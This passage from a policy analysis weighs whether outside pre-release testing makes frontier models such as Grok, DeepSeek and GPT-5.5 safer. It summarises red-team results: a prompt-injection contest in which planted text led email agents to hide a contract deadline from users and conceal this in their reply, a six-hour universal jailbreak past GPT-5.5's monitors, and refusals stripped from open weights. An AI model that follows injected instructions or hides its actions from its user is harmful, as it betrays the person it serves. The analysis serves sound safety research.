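The Grok 4.5 card, published three months later, names several outside companies, including Mercor and Artificial Analysis, that ran benchmarks of coding and office work. SpaceXAI reports no outside safety testing in the card and says its main purpose is to describe what the model can do.

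The framework also mentions outside advice on what to test for. The non-profit SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, NIST and a consortium of biologists helped xAI identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where a model should refuse to assist, and SecureBio also helped write the restricted questions. On outside review, xAI said only that it "may" give qualified red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its safety documents.

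### The agreement with CAISI

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and carry out joint research. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024, about 21 months earlier, according to MeriTalk.

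The announcement doesn't name any test of a Grok model or say that xAI has to submit every new model. Grok 4.5 came out two months later, and its card doesn't mention CAISI. In September, xAI published a long post about outside testing that promised "more third-party evaluations" but didn't mention CAISI either.

This silence is only weak evidence that no test took place. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on models that developers never released, and it has published reports on only a few. By November, according to the Associated Press, it had stopped publishing its research. It may have tested Grok 4.5 or 4.6 and told only xAI and the government. An unpublished test would still be little help to customers who want to know whether Grok is safe to use.

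### What outsiders found in later Grok models

Outsiders have tested at least three later Grok models after release. None of these testers repeated SplxAI's or Holistic AI's tests, so the results can't show exactly how much Grok improved.

In Cisco's study of Grok 4.1 Fast, single-prompt attacks worked far less often than SplxAI's had on Grok 4, even without a customer's system prompt. This is consistent with xAI adding its own safety prompt by then. But most attacks still succeeded when the attacker could continue the conversation and the model couldn't reason before answering. xAI's internal jailbreak test for Grok 4.1 used only single messages, and at most 2% of the attacks worked.

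FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 was relatively cheap to jailbreak, which seems to conflict with xAI's claim that the model "stays robust" under attack. Both could be right, because xAI measured how often a large collection of known attacks works on average, while FAR.AI estimated what it costs a determined person to find an attack that works reliably. FAR.AI's estimate is more relevant to the risk from a capable attacker.

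The most favourable result comes from an independent analysis of Grok 4.6 by LatchBio, which publishes benchmarks for AI agents in biology. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) summarises the analysis, which LatchBio released on 1 September 2026. The benchmark mixes routine research tasks with 46 dangerous ones that look like ordinary research, with the hazard hidden in attached data or mislabelled files. An agent that reacts only to words like "toxin" would refuse the routine work and miss the disguised threats. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and it was the only model to score above 50% on both.

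The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a model scores well only if both are high. A model that refused everything would score zero, and one that refused 90% of the dangerous tasks but completed only 20% of the routine ones would score about 33%. Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1% across different set-ups. It was the best-balanced model, but it still failed to refuse about four in ten of the disguised tasks.

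In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI reported that the model correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests. xAI says that Grok 4.6 refuses much better than Grok 4.5, yet LatchBio's harder outside test still produced a figure of 59.2%. LatchBio disguised its requests more carefully than an ordinary user would, so its figure is a better guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve than to the typical misuse that reaches xAI's filters.

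### Why did xAI make these changes?

The outside findings are the best explanation for the safety prompt that xAI put before every API request. The timing and substance fit, and no law required the prompt. But xAI never credited the testers. It wrote in the Grok 4 card that "previous generations" of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack. Holistic AI's audit of Grok 3 supports this for jailbreaks, but within days of Grok 4's launch, outsiders found that it was also willing to help with such crimes. xAI's engineers could have found the problem in their own tests and fixed it without reading the outside reports.

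xAI had more possible reasons to publish the Grok 4 card. Researchers at rival companies had complained publicly that there wasn't one, and xAI had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. European law may have contributed too. The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 18 days before the date on the card, and xAI had announced that it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The card describes Grok 4 as available to customers "including in the EU", which suggests that xAI had European regulators in mind. But the code mainly asks for reports to the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't fully explain why xAI made the card public.

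The scandal over the @grok bot's antisemitic posts probably influenced what xAI chose to measure. The card includes a test of political bias, which xAI said it included because Grok answers people on X and could affect public debate. The test asks pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and scores the difference in tone from 0 to 1. Grok 4 scored 0.36. A month later, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without, and xAI did not comment on the increase. It left the test out of the cards for Grok 4.1 and 4.20.

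California's law is the clearest cause of the December framework, because xAI states in the framework's second paragraph that it complies with the law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date on the framework. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on matters including the model's supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Grok 4.20 card, from April, has new headings for the first three of these and mentions outside evaluators. So the law may well be the reason the public knows about the outside testing of Grok 4.20. However, the law doesn't require developers to arrange such testing, and xAI's motive for arranging it is unknown.

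xAI may plausibly have signed the CAISI agreement to help it win government business. But it had been offering Grok 4 to federal agencies since July 2025, ten months before it signed, so the agreement can't have been a condition for selling to them. It might still help with more sensitive work, since it supports testing in classified settings, and Grok 4.6 reached Amazon's cloud for American government customers less than four months after the announcement. The government also had its own reasons to want more companies involved. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, and CAISI was renegotiating its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities. It looks more like CAISI was trying to sign up the whole industry than like xAI was responding to what testers had found in Grok 4.

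## Would outside testing before release have prevented these weaknesses?

Outside testers would almost certainly have found the main weaknesses in R1 and Grok 4 before release, because testers with no special access found them within days of launch. It's less clear that the developers would have fixed them. xAI had a simple fix for Grok 4's worst results, but DeepSeek's next models were still easy to jailbreak months after Cisco and others had published their findings. Outside testing also doesn't make a model secure. Attackers have got past the safeguards of models that outsiders examined before launch, though some of those models took much more effort to break.

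### The flaws were easy to find

Cisco published its R1 results 11 days after the release, and its test cost less than $50. SplxAI jailbroke Grok 4 on the third test run, and FAR.AI got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 15 minutes. An outside group with access a week before launch could have run all of these tests.

The fix for Grok 4 was also simple, since a short system prompt stopped most of SplxAI's attacks. If SplxAI had run its test in June, xAI could probably have launched Grok 4 with a similar prompt and avoided the worst results.

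R1 had no equally easy fix. Anyone who downloads the model chooses its system prompt, and DeepSeek's model card recommends not using one. DeepSeek could have added a filter to its own service, but making the model itself more robust would have required more training.

Outside testing sometimes leads to repairs. In September 2025, CAISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete security improvements from its work with UK AISI. The testers and developers have reason to present their collaboration as a success, but the developers had little reason to invent flaws in their own systems.

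These weaknesses were easy to find, which also counts against the idea that the developers needed outside testers to find them. If a stranger can jailbreak Grok 4 on the third try, an xAI employee could have done it too. Perhaps nobody at xAI tried, in which case outsiders would have told the company something new. If somebody did try and the company launched anyway, outsiders could only have added pressure, because the developer normally decides whether to launch.

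DeepSeek's record suggests that knowing about a weakness isn't enough to get it fixed, because R1-0528 failed CAISI's jailbreak test even though findings about R1 were already public. A private warning before R1's launch might have had no more effect than the public ones did afterwards. Moonshot was warned about Kimi K3 four days before it planned to release the weights, and it released them without announcing a fix.

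### Models that outsiders tested before release also fail

CAISI reported that attackers in Gray Swan's hijacking contest succeeded at least once against all 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

Each scenario put an agent partway through an ordinary job, such as checking somebody's email for urgent messages. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read and had to use it to make the agent do a particular harmful thing. In the email scenario, the agent had to mark a notice about an important contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. The attacker usually also had to get the agent to hide what it had done in its final reply. Software checked the action, and an AI judge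 scored the reply.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 138 for an even chance of succeeding against Opus 4.5 and about 8 for Gemini. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, against Gemini in all 37, and against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it could be tested in.

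UK AISI evaluated a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, but it looked at the model's own conduct, not at hijacking. More than 400 outsiders worked on GPT-5 before its launch. Participants hijacked both models.

The contest favoured the attackers in some ways. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real criminals often lack. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. The rates therefore describe the models themselves and don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

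Even the best model is more likely to fail when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on all the models, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before it answers. These are some of the results:

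| Model | Developer | Share of collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Moonshot AI | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.5% |

Grok 4 ranked with OpenAI's GPT-5 models in resisting hijacking, behind only the Claude family. No public record shows that outsiders tested Grok 4 before its release, so a developer can apparently build a model that resists hijacking fairly well without outside testing. The result also fits xAI's own figure of 2% for Grok 4 on AgentDojo.

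The retests also suggest that an outside tester who already has a few strong attacks can learn a lot about a new model quickly and with little effort. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Gray Swan offers to run the whole collection on request. If half of those attacks worked on a new model, its developer would know before launch that it had a problem, but resisting them would be only weak evidence that the model could withstand attacks nobody had invented yet.

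### Six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards

The test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the model's system card, is a better-documented case of outsiders finding a flaw and a developer trying to fix it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful hacking requests and added two monitors. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers.

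UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many different requests. It got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI had given them, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but the version it supplied for checking had a configuration fault, so UK AISI couldn't verify that the final set-up worked.

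OpenAI doesn't date the test, but the updates and the reference to a "final configuration" suggest that it took place before launch. Other outside red teams also attacked GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak the company had verified from those campaigns. That is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses testers had shown it, but another group might still find a new one in another six hours.

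Six hours for GPT-5.5 is still far longer than the 15 minutes FAR.AI spent on V4 Pro. But the two tests used different requests, and FAR.AI started with a ready-made jailbreak, so the difference in time doesn't measure how much safer GPT-5.5 was. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains a closer comparison. UK AISI's experts attacked the biology safeguards of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the other's.

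UK AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But pre-release testing can affect how much time and skill an attacker needs, even when it doesn't prevent every attack. A jailbreak that takes a few hours of expert work would deter many casual users, but not a determined group.

Outside testing also does little to prevent weaknesses that the testers don't examine. The outside evaluators of Grok 4.20 tested its refusals and looked for deception, while hijacking attacks succeeded 33% of the time in xAI's own test. GPT-5.5 may be a milder example. VentureBeat reports that it scored 0.963 on OpenAI's hijacking test, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If those scores are the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

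### What changes once people have the weights

The timing of a test matters much less for a hosted model, because the developer can still act on a bad result after launch. OpenAI says CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to get past the protections on ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on its user's behalf. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, and because it runs the product itself, nobody could keep using the old version.

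A developer that publishes weights can release a better version, but it can't change the copies people already have. DeepSeek's improvements in the August version of V4 Pro don't affect copies of the April version, which anyone who prefers weak safeguards has a reason to keep.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* set out this argument in July 2026. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes, control who has access and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options. People can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines. UK AISI concluded that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

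The institute also described the benefits of open-weight models. Organisations can run one without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and pay only for computing. They can rely on it because no company can change it or switch it off. Researchers can study it in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow, and UK AISI does some of that research itself. Open models are also cheap. One long run in a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Most of these benefits depend on private use and permanent access, which also make misuse hard to stop.

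The benefit of testing an open-weight model before release depends on who the weakness harms. Hijacking harms the person running the model, so they have no reason to remove the model's resistance to it. If outsiders found the weakness before release and the developer trained it away, every copy would be safer. Companies that offer customers an open-weight model would benefit from better refusals in the same way.

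But a criminal who downloads the model can cheaply train the refusals out of it, however good they are. A pre-release test would affect him only if it changed whether the developer published the weights or what the model learned in training. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not survive further training.

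The argument was weaker when DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic, the model's most alarmed critic, conceded that R1 had not shown direct capabilities relevant to national security. Open models have since become better at hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. UK AISI said its evaluations of these models had been "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

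A developer can offer the model on its own service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and publish the weights after outsiders have tested it. This helps only if the developer waits for the results before publishing the weights and is willing to postpone their release.

### Testing or spending?

OpenAI and Anthropic invite outsiders to test their models before release, and their models usually do well in outside tests. DeepSeek's 2025 models had no known outside testing before release and did badly. Testing before release may not explain the difference, because companies willing to allow it probably also spend more on safeguards.

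An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against models from five careful companies and 90% of the time against models from five careless ones, and outside testing has no effect. If four of the careful companies and one of the careless ones invite testers, attacks will succeed on average 26% of the time against the tested models and 74% of the time against the untested ones. The 48-point gap would arise entirely because careful companies were more likely to invite testers.

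UK AISI wrote in its trends report that the strength of safeguards appears to depend mostly on the effort and resources that go into "developing, testing, and deploying" them. But testing is part of that effort, so this doesn't separate the two explanations either.

The evidence counts against a third explanation, that more capable models are harder to break. UK AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak relationship, but with only 13 models it could easily be due to chance. They thought a model's family and the way its developer trained it mattered more. Attacks on the three Claude models in the contest succeeded between 0.5% and 1.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a science test, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time.

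A company's wealth alone doesn't explain the results, since Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96% of Cisco's requests. The results probably depend on how much a company spends on safeguards, which isn't public. The contest also covered models from only nine developers, so even complete records of their testing and spending would leave few cases to compare.

Testing may also lead a company to spend more on safeguards, for example if a manager sees outsiders break the model in an afternoon and hires more people to work on the problem. Some of the benefit of that spending would then be due to the test, and comparing only companies with equal budgets would hide it.

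### Evidence that could separate them

A developer could find out what outside testers add by finishing its own testing, depositing a sealed list of the weaknesses it knows about, and then letting the outsiders test the model. Any serious weakness they find that isn't on the list is one the company would have missed. The outsiders would then test the repaired model with new attacks, since repeating the old ones would show only that the developer had blocked those. The GPT-5.5 test came close to including this retest, and UK AISI could have checked the repairs if the configuration had worked.

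A developer could also randomly choose which subjects outsiders test before launch. For example, outsiders might test fraud, hijacking and chemistry while the developer's own staff test three other subjects, with the same budget for each subject. Another group would attack all six after launch. If the model resisted attacks better in the first three, outside testing would be the most likely reason. Six subjects is a small sample, so the developer would have to repeat this over several models. The method might understate the benefit, because a fix in one subject can help in another.

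Comparing companies would require a common test that runs repeatedly, and Gray Swan's contest could provide one. Gray Swan ran it again in the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Researchers could check whether a developer's ranking improved after it began giving outsiders early access, compared with developers whose practice hadn't changed.

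Google's results improved, but the dates make it difficult to credit its testing agreement with CAISI. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst attack success rate in the 2025 contest, and Google's models had the best results on Gray Swan's tracker in late 2026. Google DeepMind signed the agreement in between, in May 2026. But Gemini 3 Pro had already cut the success rate from 45% to 16% in the retests that Dziemian and colleagues published in March. Google was also working with UK AISI before it signed with CAISI, so the agreement doesn't clearly mark when outside testing began.

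These comparisons would also need information that companies don't usually publish, such as how many people and how much computing power they devote to safeguards, and when outsiders first had access to each model. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a company improved because of the tests or because it increased its safety budget in the same month.
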